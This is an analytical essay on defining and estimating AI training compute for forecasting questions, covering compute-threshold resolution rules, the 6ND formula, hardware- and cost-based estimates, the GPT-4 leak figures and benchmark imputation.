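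Combining several models raises a similar problem. Suppose a lab trains ten models with 3e23 FLOP each and uses them as the starting point for a single mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. The Commission's guidelines include the compute behind the combined parameters, which appears to mean a total of 3e24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommended counting only the largest training run, which gives 3e23 FLOP, because joining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They acknowledged that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute, though they had seen no evidence of it. Neither figure includes any training after the models are combined.

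The question writer also has to decide when a new version counts as a new model. In its projections of how many models will pass compute thresholds, Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 had no new pre-training run. Epoch notes that some policy frameworks might count each released variant separately. A question about the number of models above a threshold could therefore have different answers depending on the counting rule.

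Later versions of a model can also affect the date on which it crosses the threshold. Suppose a lab releases a model in January after using 1.9e24 FLOP, then adds 3e23 of further training in June. The Commission counts later training by the same developer as part of the same model, so the total reaches 2.2e24 in June. If the question uses the model's first release date, the recorded crossing would be in January, before the model had used enough compute.

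### Which date counts

A developer can cross a threshold long before outsiders hear of it. If GPT-4's training ran at a steady pace for the leaked 90 to 100 days, it reached a tenth of its total compute after nine or ten days, around May 2022. OpenAI finished training the model that August and released it in March 2023. These dates span about ten months, and the median forecast on the China question missed by 36 days, so counting a different date could easily have mattered more than the forecasters' error.

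In a question about when a lab will "train" a model, the literal date is the end of training, or perhaps the moment when the compute used so far passes the threshold. Developers often keep both dates private. The forecasters in 2019 instead chose the first public announcement, after one of them pointed out that OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 had trained for ten months. An announcement is easy to date, but it may come well before anyone can use the model, and a model that a lab keeps secret never counts. Epoch AI's data has the same gap because it can include only publicly known models.

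The RAND Forecasting Initiative dates a model by its publication date in Epoch's database. If a developer releases a model without a compute figure, RAND waits for Epoch's estimate, then resolves the question as of the publication date and ignores forecasts made after that date. Barnett chose a stricter rule for his questions on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. His market *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China* requires a credible report of the run to appear before 1 January 2027. Mantic's page for the 1e26 question is a copy of this market. If a lab releases a qualifying model in December 2026 and the first credible calculation appears in January 2027, Barnett's market resolves No, whereas it would resolve Yes under RAND's date rule.

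A date rule should also cover models that already exist when the question opens. RAND will void its 1e27 question if new information shows that a model published before the question opened had used at least that much compute. Epoch estimated that Grok 4, which came out two months before the opening, used 5e26. Estimates like this can easily be off by a factor of two. If the true figure turned out to be twice as high, RAND would have to void the question, however many later models had passed 1e27.

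### A Chinese company or a run in China

Metaculus questions describe Chinese developers in several ways. The 10% question uses "Chinese AI Lab", and others use "actor", "entity" or "organization". Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* specifies a "Chinese firm". A university is an organization but not a firm, so Tsinghua University's GLM-130B would qualify under "organization" but not under "Chinese firm". "Actor" could also include a government or a military laboratory, which may matter for a question about national capabilities.

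Barnett's Manifold questions depend on where the training happens. *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^25 FLOP in China* has a lower threshold than his market with a 2027 deadline, and its deadline was the start of 2025. Both markets accept a report of the location and the FLOP calculation from a recognised news outlet, a government or an academic paper. If someone credible later debunks the report, the market resolves as No, and if credible sources disagree without reaching a consensus, it resolves as ambiguous. One user asked Barnett whether GLM-4, a model from Zhipu AI, counted towards the 1e25 market. To count under these criteria, it needed a source for where Zhipu trained it as well as for the FLOP calculation.

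The criteria suggest estimating FLOP as the speed "consumed" by the computers times the time they spent on training. "Consumed" presumably means the speed they achieved, but a journalist might use the chips' advertised peak speed instead. At 40% utilization, that would inflate the estimate by a factor of 2.5, so a run that performed only 4e25 operations would appear to reach the 1e26 threshold.

Offshore training is a bigger problem for these markets. A trader on the 1e26 market wrote that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek increasingly train on Nvidia chips in Singapore and Malaysia, and that such runs would not count. The trader offered no evidence about the individual companies but read the criteria correctly. The trader estimated a 68% chance of Yes when the market stood at 86%, largely because offshore runs would not count, but also because of the size of the gap in compute and doubts about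 media coverage. The market later fell to 71%.

Chinese companies have good technical reasons to train abroad. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* compares the links that carry data between chips, which can slow a large training run if their bandwidth is too low. Nvidia's links are over ten times faster than the standard connection used with Huawei's Ascend 910C chip, and Huawei's newer custom network still has less than half of Nvidia's bandwidth. The companies with the largest training plans therefore have the most to gain from renting Nvidia chips overseas. A rule that counts only runs trained in China could exclude the runs that bring the country closest to the frontier.

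A No on Barnett's market could mean that Chinese companies lacked the compute, that they used it in Malaysia, or that nobody published the location. A Yes wouldn't necessarily mean that a Chinese company trained the model, because a foreign company's run in China would also qualify. The criteria don't cover a model that is pre-trained in one country and finished in another. If a company used 9e25 FLOP in China and 2e25 in Singapore, the model would pass 1e26 only if both stages counted.

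The same rule can work against the United States. Manifold's *Will the largest machine learning training run (in FLOP)* asks whether the largest run as of the end of 2030 will have taken place in the United States. If an American company set that record at a data centre in the Gulf, the question would resolve No.

It is usually better to ask about nationality and location separately. For example, the Metaculus question about a Chinese firm is whether a Chinese frontier model, if one exists, will have been trained mainly on Chinese chips. A companion question was about US cloud computing, which forecasters gave a 24% chance. With separate questions, readers can tell whether Chinese companies are expected to reach the frontier and whose hardware they are expected to use.

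### Clauses for a question writer

A new version of the 10% question could use the following clauses:

- **Compute:** Count pre-training and post-training, including attempts the model generates during reinforcement learning. Exclude failed runs, experiments, evaluations and the generation of reusable synthetic data.
- **Inherited models:** Count a base model's compute only if the same developer carried out or paid for its training. If the developer combines several of its own models, add their compute and count any shared base once.
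- **Arithmetic:** Treat a multiply-add as two operations and count all precisions equally. Use operations performed, not peak chip speed, and exclude calculations repeated to save memory.
- **Date:** Use the day on which people outside the developer can first use the version that meets the threshold. Accept compute estimates published later, up to a stated cut-off.
- **Developer:** Include companies, universities and government laboratories with headquarters in mainland China on that date, wherever they train the model. Say how to treat Hong Kong, foreign subsidiaries and joint projects.
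- **Earlier models:** State whether the question resolves or is annulled if a model released before it opened turns out to qualify.
- **Sources:** Name the acceptable sources, say which takes priority, and check that each counts compute in the way the question does.

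## Estimating compute from published or reported training details

The simplest ways to estimate a model's training compute are to multiply a few figures about the model or about the chips that trained it. Most of the large errors come from using the wrong number for one of them.

### Counting the operations

The rule of thumb for language models, written with symbols, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and D is the number of training tokens. Text that the model reads twice counts twice.

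The 6 is about how many arithmetic operations training performs per parameter for each token. Nearly all of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the same matrices and does two calculations at each one. The first finds how the error would change if the parameters changed, which determines the update. The second finds how the error would change if the matrix's inputs changed, which is used in the layer before it. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter to the original two.

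Alibaba's Qwen2-72B is an easy case, because Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, give both inputs. The model has 72 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and learned from 7 trillion tokens:

6 × 7.2e10 × 7e12 = 3.0e24 FLOP

That estimate is 44% above the 10% line. A 72-billion-parameter model would fall below the line only if it were trained on fewer than about 4.9 trillion tokens, so rounding in the published figures can't change the answer. The previous generation, Qwen1.5, had 3 trillion tokens of training data, which gives 1.3e24 FLOP for a model with 72 billion parameters. The extra training data was therefore enough to put a model of this size over the line.

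Compute estimates can be wrong even for a well-documented model. Yang and colleagues also describe a dataset of 12 trillion tokens, which Alibaba made by relaxing its quality filter. A trial model trained on it was not significantly better, and Alibaba used it for only one released model, the smallest, which has 0.5 billion parameters. Pairing the 12 trillion tokens with the 72 billion parameters would give an estimate of 5.2e24 FLOP, which is 70% too high.

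### What the formula leaves out

The formula is an approximation, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, show what it drops. They put the forward pass at roughly

2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

operations per token. Context length is how many tokens the model reads at once, and width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. The second term covers part of attention, the step in which the model compares a token with the ones before it. These comparisons use no parameters of their own, so 2N misses them. Kaplan and colleagues left the term out of their compute estimates because it was small for their models, which mostly read 1,024 tokens at a time.

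Newer models use much longer contexts. Qwen2-72B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Alibaba used a context of 4,096 tokens for most of pre-training, where the missing term adds about 4%, then raised it to 32,768 near the end, where the term adds about 30%. If a tenth of the training tokens came at the longer length, the true total would be about 3.2e24, or 6% above the formula's estimate. Since the formula's estimate is too low, correcting it wouldn't change the conclusion that Qwen2-72B crossed the threshold, but a similar correction could matter for a model that appears to fall just short.

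Counting embedding parameters causes an error in the other direction. These parameters form a table that converts each possible token into a list of numbers, and looking up an entry takes essentially no arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues therefore excluded them from N. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study counted all parameters, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) identifies this as one difference between the two studies.

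Whether to count the parameters in lookup tables matters for small models. Epoch AI added up the operations in every layer of the original 2017 transformer and got 6.97e18 FLOP. The model had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens in training, so the short formula gives 9.6e18 FLOP, which is 38% too high. Excluding the roughly 62 million parameters in the lookup tables lowers the estimate to 6.8e18 FLOP, close to the detailed count. In Qwen2-72B, the lookup table holds less than 2% of the parameters, so an estimator can ignore it.

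### Active and total parameters

A mixture-of-experts model can lead to a much larger error. N must count only the active parameters, because the chip does no arithmetic with parameters that a token doesn't use, but developers often advertise the more impressive total.

DeepSeek's V2, released in May 2024, has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens:

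6 × 2.1e10 × 8.1e12 = 1.0e24 FLOP

That is about half of the 10% line. With the total parameter count, the same formula gives 1.1e25, which is over five times the line and above the EU's threshold of 1e25. No plausible error in the token count would change the estimate as much, since V2 would have needed 16.7 trillion tokens to reach the line with the active parameter count. Epoch AI lists V2 at 1.0e24 and Qwen2-72B at 3.0e24, which match these calculations.

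The table repeats the comparison for two other mixture-of-experts models. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 come from *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP using active | FLOP using total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 7 trillion | 3.0e24 | 3.0e24 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 57 billion | 14 billion | 4.5 trillion | 3.8e23 | 1.5e24 |
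| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0e24 | 1.1e25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 | 6.0e25 |

DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute, estimated from the parameters active for each token. Using its total parameters instead would wrongly put the figure at nearly three times GPT-4's.

The estimate for Qwen2-57B-A14B also needs to include the compute used to train Qwen2-7B, the smaller model Alibaba built it from. Qwen2-7B had already trained on 7 trillion tokens, and the 4.5 trillion tokens in the table are in addition to those. Training Qwen2-7B took 2.9e23 FLOP, which brings the total to 6.7e23 FLOP. Counting only the final model's own training would miss over 40% of the compute.

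### Estimating from the hardware

Sometimes outsiders know more about the chips than about the model. The formula is then

C = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Epoch AI uses OpenAI's ImageGPT as its example. OpenAI said that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where a V100-day is one V100 chip running for a day. At a peak of 1.25e14 FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilization of 30%, this comes to 8.1e21 FLOP.

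An estimate can use total chip-hours instead of separate figures for the number of chips and the length of the run. This is useful because Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that they could estimate chip-hours more often than training time. The total should include only chip-hours from the final run. They estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, once experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning and evaluation are included, so an estimate based on everything a cluster did in the year of the run could be too high by the same factor.

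A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Nvidia's A100 can do 19.5 trillion operations per second in the 32-bit format and 312 trillion in the 16-bit format, according to *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast written before GPT-4 came out. *Report on Frontier Model Training* gives 624 trillion for 8-bit integers. The highest of these speeds is 32 times the lowest, so an estimator has to know or guess which one applies.

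Utilization is harder to determine, and the word has two meanings. For Google's PaLM, SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* gives a "model" utilization of 46.2% and a "hardware" utilization of 57.8%. The hardware figure includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, while the model figure excludes them. If a question excludes repeated calculations, the model figure is the right one, and using the hardware figure would raise the estimate by 25%.

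Epoch prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess about utilization. DeepSeek-V3 shows how much that guess can affect an estimate, since its developer published enough to try both methods. According to the survey, training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800. This is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but nearly the same peak speed for this kind of work. At the 16-bit peak of about 9.9e14 FLOP/s and the usual utilization of 30–50%, those hours imply between 3.0e24 and 5.0e24 FLOP. Counting operations gives 3.3e24 FLOP, which is within that range and implies a utilization of 33%.

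But an estimator who knew that DeepSeek used an 8-bit format for much of the run might reasonably double the peak speed and get 6.0e24 to 9.9e24. That whole range is too high, because the 8-bit format did not double the useful work and a utilization of 30–50% should not be paired with the 8-bit peak. Counting the operations avoids this error because it uses neither peak speed nor utilization.

Uncertainty in the inputs also compounds, but multiplying their extremes can overstate the uncertainty in the total. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, with each range running from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Multiplying the two low figures and then the two high ones gives totals that differ by a factor of 4.6. If the errors are independent, both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so an 80% range for the product spans a factor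 of only about 3.

### GPT-4 from second-hand reports

Estimates of GPT-4's training compute usually take their inputs from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), an article that SemiAnalysis published for paying subscribers on 10 July 2023. Patel and Wong credit "many sources" but name none. By the next day, The Decoder (2023) had reported that the article's details had leaked on Twitter and Pastebin. The "GPT-4 leak" was therefore a leak of this paid article, not of an OpenAI document.

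Copies of the text are still easy to find. One of them, *GPT-4 Tokens*, adds a utilization of 32–36% to the familiar 25,000 A100s and 90 to 100 days. With the 16-bit peak, the lowest and highest combinations are:

25,000 × 3.12e14 × 0.32 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 1.9e25 FLOP

25,000 × 3.12e14 × 0.36 × 100 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 2.4e25 FLOP

The leaked text gives 2.15e25 FLOP. If these inputs are right, the 10% threshold is between 9% and 11% of GPT-4's compute. Using the 32-bit peak throughput would have given a total of about 1.4e24 FLOP for GPT-4, which is below the 10% threshold.

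The leak also describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, about 280 billion of them active, trained on 13 trillion tokens including repeats. Counting operations with the active parameters gives 6 × 2.8e11 × 1.3e13 = 2.2e25 FLOP. (Total parameters would give 1.4e26.) The two methods agree almost exactly, which looks like strong confirmation.

The hardware calculation probably isn't an independent check on the count of 2.2e25 operations for GPT-4. At full speed, 25,000 A100s could perform 6.1e25 operations in 90 days or 6.7e25 in 100 days. Dividing 2.2e25 by these totals gives about 36% and 32%, the two ends of the leaked utilization range. Most likely, someone worked out the utilization from the count, so the hardware calculation just reproduces the count. In that case, 36% utilization belongs with the 90-day run and 32% with the 100-day run, and both pairs give about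 2.2e25. The range from 1.9e25 to 2.4e25 comes from mixing up these pairs, so it doesn't measure how uncertain GPT-4's compute is.

The pasted text also gives the compute for a forward pass as about 560 TFLOP (trillion operations) per token. Two operations for each of 280 billion parameters make 560 billion, so the unit should be GFLOP and the printed figure is a thousand times too large. This looks like a slip and doesn't affect the total, but it is a reason to redo the arithmetic before relying on any figure in the text.

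According to the text, OpenAI also trained GPT-4 to handle images, using roughly 2 trillion more tokens after the text-only pre-training. If all 280 billion active parameters took part, that stage used about 3.4e24 FLOP, which would raise GPT-4's total by around 15% and exceed the 10% threshold on its own. The leaked total of 2.15e25 FLOP appears to exclude this stage, since training on 13 trillion tokens already accounts for the full amount.

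### Whether the 2.1e25 figure came from the leak

The dates suggest that Epoch didn't copy its figure for GPT-4, 2.1e25 FLOP, from the leaked 2.15e25, although the two are close. Metaculus opened the China question on 30 May 2023, 41 days before Patel and Wong's article, and the question's title equates 2.1e24 FLOP with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Unless someone edited the title later, an estimate of 2.1e25 was in circulation before the leak. That estimate was very likely Epoch's, although the title includes no source.

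Epoch's estimate of 2e25 FLOP could have been reached without Patel and Wong's article. The figure of 25,000 A100s was circulating around the time of GPT-4's release, when online commenters attributed it to an investment bank's note. One of them combined it with a 90-day run and 50% utilization to get roughly 3e25 FLOP. Lowering the utilization to about 35%, which is well within the usual range, gives 2e25.

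How far the leak supports the earlier estimate depends on where its details came from. Epoch AI says that it estimated GPT-4's compute from hardware and training time, while the leaked total seems to be based on parameters and tokens. If the parameter and token counts came from people who had worked on GPT-4, two separate methods gave nearly the same result, and 2.1e25 is more credible. The agreement means very little if outsiders chose the token count to fit the rumours about chips. The "many sources" could be insiders or outsiders. Epoch's current record is also not fully independent of the leak, because Lee was still using the leaked run length of 90 to 100 days for GPT-4 in December 2025.

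Other rumours put the cluster at about 10,000 A100s. That many chips would need around six months at 40% utilization to reach 2e25 FLOP, which is possible. With the leaked run length and utilization, they would reach only 8.7e24 FLOP, and the threshold meant to mark 10% of GPT-4's compute would actually be 24% of it. The 2e25 estimate could therefore be right even if the leaked chip count is wrong, but only if the run was also longer than the leak says.

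Metaculus used Epoch's estimate to resolve a question by Tamay (2022), *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*. The combined prediction of its 43 forecasters was 1.3e25. Metaculus resolved the question at 2.1e25 in October 2023, three months after the leak. Epoch's estimate was about 1.6 times the forecast, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how far the forecast was from the true figure.

### How Epoch assigns its confidence labels

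Epoch AI rates a record as Confident, Likely or Speculative based on which parts of the estimate rest on assumptions and how wrong those assumptions could be.

Epoch AI labels a record Confident if the developer reported the compute, model size and dataset size directly, or if Epoch's staff could calculate a missing value with no assumptions or only an ordinary one, such as a utilization between 30% and 50%. Further ambiguity can make a record Likely. For example, the developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix hardware, which could change the estimate by a factor of 4. Speculative is mostly for estimates that rest almost entirely on credible ranges for unreported inputs, such as the chips and the training time. GPT-4 is Speculative because its inputs came second-hand.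 On one of its graphs, Epoch AI puts a question mark beside Speculative models to warn readers against treating their estimates as precise.

By these rules, Qwen2-72B and DeepSeek-V2 both qualify as Confident. That label allows for an error of a factor of 3 either way, which gives a range of 1.0e24 to 9.1e24 for Qwen2-72B and 3.4e23 to 3.1e24 for DeepSeek-V2. Both ranges contain the 10% line, so the label alone doesn't show which side of it each model is on, although the published inputs do. Confident is the narrowest label Epoch has, and it covers everything from a fully documented model to one with a guessed utilization. For a model near a threshold, the inputs in the record's notes are much more informative than the label.

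Estimates of GPT-4's compute are therefore less certain than those of the models forecasters compare with it. On the central estimates, Qwen2-72B used 14% as much compute as GPT-4, and nearly all the uncertainty in that percentage comes from GPT-4. The leaked inputs imply a range of 12% to 16%. The factor of 31 that goes with GPT-4's Speculative label implies a range of 0.5% to 450%. That is surely too wide, because OpenAI would have needed several hundred thousand A100s to reach the upper end of GPT-4's compute interval in 100 days.

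Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives GPT-4 a different grade, "Low-precision", which sits between "High-precision" and "Speculative". The grade differs because the list uses "Speculative" in another way, not because Epoch rates the estimate as more reliable there. Most of the models graded Speculative on the list have no compute figure, only an argument that they probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP. GPT-4 has a figure, so it is graded Low-precision, as are many models whose compute Epoch inferred from test scores.

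The grade on that list depends more on the quality of the inputs than on the method. Epoch also estimated the compute for xAI's Grok 3 from hardware and training time, but that estimate is graded High-precision because Epoch could draw on published material and statements from xAI and its owner, Elon Musk.

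## Estimating compute when the developer discloses little

For many of the best-known models, outsiders know neither the size nor the chips used for training. Estimators then infer training compute from evidence such as test scores, spending, prices and occasional remarks by executives.

### Test scores

Benchmark imputation infers a model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI starts by collecting scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, for models with known compute. For each test, it fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the scores as compute rises. Weak models score near the level of guessing, stronger ones climb steeply, and the best flatten out near the maximum. A simple version of the curve is

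$s = f + \frac{m - f}{1 + e^{-k(\log_{10} C - x_0)}}$

Here *s* is the score, *C* is training compute, *f* is the score from guessing and *m* is the highest possible score. The fit supplies *k*, which sets how steep the curve is, and *x*₀, which sets where the steepest part falls. To estimate an unknown model's compute, solve the same equation for *C*:

$\log_{10} C = x_0 + \frac{1}{k} \ln\frac{s - f}{m - s}$

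Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, and the fit gives *x*₀ = 24 and *k* = 1.5. A model that scores 80% then has an estimated training compute of 4.7e24 FLOP. A score of 82% would raise the estimate by about 25%, to 5.9e24. Near the top of the scale, a two-point increase from 95% to 97% more than doubles the estimate, from 5.7e25 to 1.3e26. Rewording the questions can move a score by a couple of points, so a test that the best models have nearly mastered is almost useless for estimating their compute.

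The final estimate is the median over all the tests. If three tests give 3e24, 4.7e24 and 2e25, the median is 4.7e24, while the mean would be 9.2e24. Using the median reduces the effect of one test on which the model did unusually well, perhaps because its training data contained similar questions.

The estimate also depends on the choice of comparison models, because developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same compute. A curve fitted to old, inefficient models would overestimate a newer model's compute. When Epoch AI estimated compute for leading models of 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it expected them to be more efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family. It therefore kept only comparison models that did at least as well for their compute as Llama 3.

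### How far off the imputed figures are

Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute. It refit the curves without those models, then estimated their compute from their scores. In one round it left out the whole Llama 3 family.

| Model left out | Known FLOP | Imputed FLOP | Imputed ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
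| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest model | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle model | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 |

The imputed compute was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2. Its known compute is about half the 10% threshold, but its imputed compute is more than twice the threshold. A forecaster with only the test scores would have wrongly concluded that this model put a Chinese lab over the threshold.

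The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 is the only one in the table on the wrong side of 2.1e24 FLOP, but most of the other models were far from that threshold. Two of the seven estimates, those for Qwen2.5-72B and the middle Llama 3 model, are on the wrong side of the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. The method can therefore sort models whose compute differs by a factor of ten or more, but it is poor at deciding close cases.

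The error test also allows a rough conversion from an imputed figure to a probability. If errors are equally likely in either direction on a logarithmic scale, an average factor of 2.2 and an upper limit of 5.0 both fit a standard deviation of about 0.36 orders of magnitude. On that assumption, an imputed 4.6e24 FLOP means an 83% chance that the true figure is above 2.1e24. To be 95% sure, a forecaster would need an imputed figure of at least 8e24.

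Those probabilities are likely too high for Chinese models. The compute estimates for all three Chinese models in the test were too high, typically by a factor of about two. Three models is a small sample, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. A lab that is short of chips has to get more performance out of each operation, so its models look as if they used more compute than they did. A question about when China will cross a threshold could therefore resolve too early if it relied on imputed figures.

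The estimate also depends on which models are included in the fit. Llama 3 405B's training compute was estimated at 2.6e25 FLOP when it was the only model left out, and at 4.6e25 FLOP when its smaller relatives were left out too.

Imputation also becomes less accurate over time unless newer models are added to the comparison set. Epoch AI declined to impute compute for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it came out later than the comparison models, and improved algorithms would have made the estimate too high. It recorded only that the model probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP, since it performed at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google had plenty of hardware.

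Imputed figures can also lead to circular reasoning. A plot of test scores against compute that includes them will show a close relationship, because those figures were estimated from the scores. Epoch AI advises excluding imputed figures from such analyses, and its database has a field for the estimation method, which makes them easy to filter out.

### Why imputation fails for reasoning models

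A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which uses much more compute per answer. Developers teach this mainly through reinforcement learning after pre-training. The reinforcement learning and the extra compute per answer can both raise test scores sharply while adding relatively little to training compute, so Epoch AI did not impute compute for OpenAI's o1 and o3.

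Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show how large the problem is. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models alongside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

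| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built them on the same or very similar pre-trained models. Yet o3's AECI score is 22 points higher than GPT-4o's. Ranking the models by score alone would put o3 above GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 clearly had better pre-training and almost certainly a larger pre-training run. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140. Radar Digital, in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), cautions that Anthropic measured the AECI scores under varying test conditions, but a gap of 22 points is hard to explain that way.

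Epoch AI judged that o1 and o3 each probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP, without estimating a specific figure, because OpenAI had probably built both on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. It expected the "mini" versions to fall below that level because they are small. Where a developer also releases the model on which it built its reasoning model, an estimator can use the earlier model's scores instead. For example, it would be better to impute compute from DeepSeek-V3's scores than from R1's, though any reinforcement learning would then need a separate estimate.

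### Training cost

Executives sometimes say what a model cost to train. Dividing the cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and the hardware formula does the rest:

C = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its 16-bit peak, each dollar buys about 7e17 FLOP. At that rate, $20 million buys 1.4e25 FLOP and $50 million buys 3.6e25. Reaching 10% of GPT-4's compute would cost about $3 million.

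Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI had imputed 3.6e25 FLOP from its test scores, which would cost $50 million at the prices above. The cost and the test scores are separate kinds of evidence, so their agreement makes the estimate more credible. Amodei also said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training, which makes it unlikely that the model depended on a larger, undisclosed training run.

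Epoch estimated the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from cost alone. Anthropic's comments suggested "a few tens of millions of dollars", which Epoch converted to 3.4e25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26, or about a factor of three either way. The range is wide partly because the wording is vague and partly because the price of a chip-hour depends on the contract and on whether the developer owns its chips. A stated cost may also include failed runs or salaries, which would make the estimate too high.

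Estimates based on training cost depend on the assumed hourly price of computing. For Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, Epoch AI combined the model's known cost with the rates of Scaleway, a French cloud provider, and got 1.1e25 FLOP. If Mistral paid 10% more per hour, the figure falls to the EU's threshold of 1e25. If it negotiated a discount, the true figure is higher. This uncertainty doesn't affect whether the model passed 10% of GPT-4's compute, since Mistral would have to have paid about five times Scaleway's rates for the estimate to fall below that level.

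### Chips and running time

The hardware formula also works when the inputs are rough guesses. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, those ranges give 1.2e26 FLOP at the low ends, 5.6e26 at the high ends and about 2.6e26 in the middle.

Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4e25, apparently because Epoch imputed the figure from test scores. The estimate based on training hardware is four times higher. Even with the fewest chips, the shortest run and 30% utilization, the hardware estimate is still 9.2e25 FLOP, so the two methods are hard to reconcile.

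The hardware figure looks more credible because imputing compute from performance underestimates a large run that produces a mediocre model, and GPT-4.5 was disappointing for its size. Transformer reports that Josh You of Epoch believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Elsewhere in the same list, Epoch groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model, and it estimates Grok 3's training compute at 4.6e26 FLOP.

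A developer's total stock of chips can also set an upper limit on its training compute. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000. If these were all H100s at 40% utilization, 200,000 of them would need nearly five months, and finishing in three would take about 325,000. Transformer also cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute was used to answer users. If the company had put every remaining chip into one three-month run, with nothing left for experiments, it would have reached about 8.6e26 FLOP. This is strong evidence against a 1e27 model from OpenAI in early 2025, regardless of test scores.

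The same reasoning is nearly useless at the 10% threshold. Around 700 H100s, or 2,200 A100s, could perform 2.1e24 operations in 90 days at 40% utilization. Any large Chinese technology company could plausibly have had that many, so an estimator could not use its chip stock to rule out that it crossed the threshold. To conclude that it did, the estimator would also need evidence that the company devoted the chips to a single model.

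### Price and speed

A model's price and speed offer clues to how many active parameters it has. A model with more active parameters needs more arithmetic and more memory reads per token, so it is slower and more expensive to run on the same hardware. An estimator can compare the model's price and speed with those of models of known size, or calculate the running cost directly and guess the seller's profit margin.

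Epoch's estimate of about 5e25 FLOP for GPT-5 draws on clues such as price and speed. The operation-counting formula needs both the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, and the latter can't be inferred directly from price. An estimate of 5e25 FLOP would correspond to 83 trillion tokens if GPT-5 had 100 billion active parameters, or 42 trillion if it had 200 billion. Reinforcement learning adds compute that can't be inferred from price or speed.

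Many estimators fill the gap by assuming that the developer used a fixed number of tokens per parameter. If that ratio is *r*, the formula becomes

C ≈ 6 × N × (r × N) = 6rN²

Because the method squares N, an estimate of model size that is twice the true value gives a compute estimate that is four times the true value.

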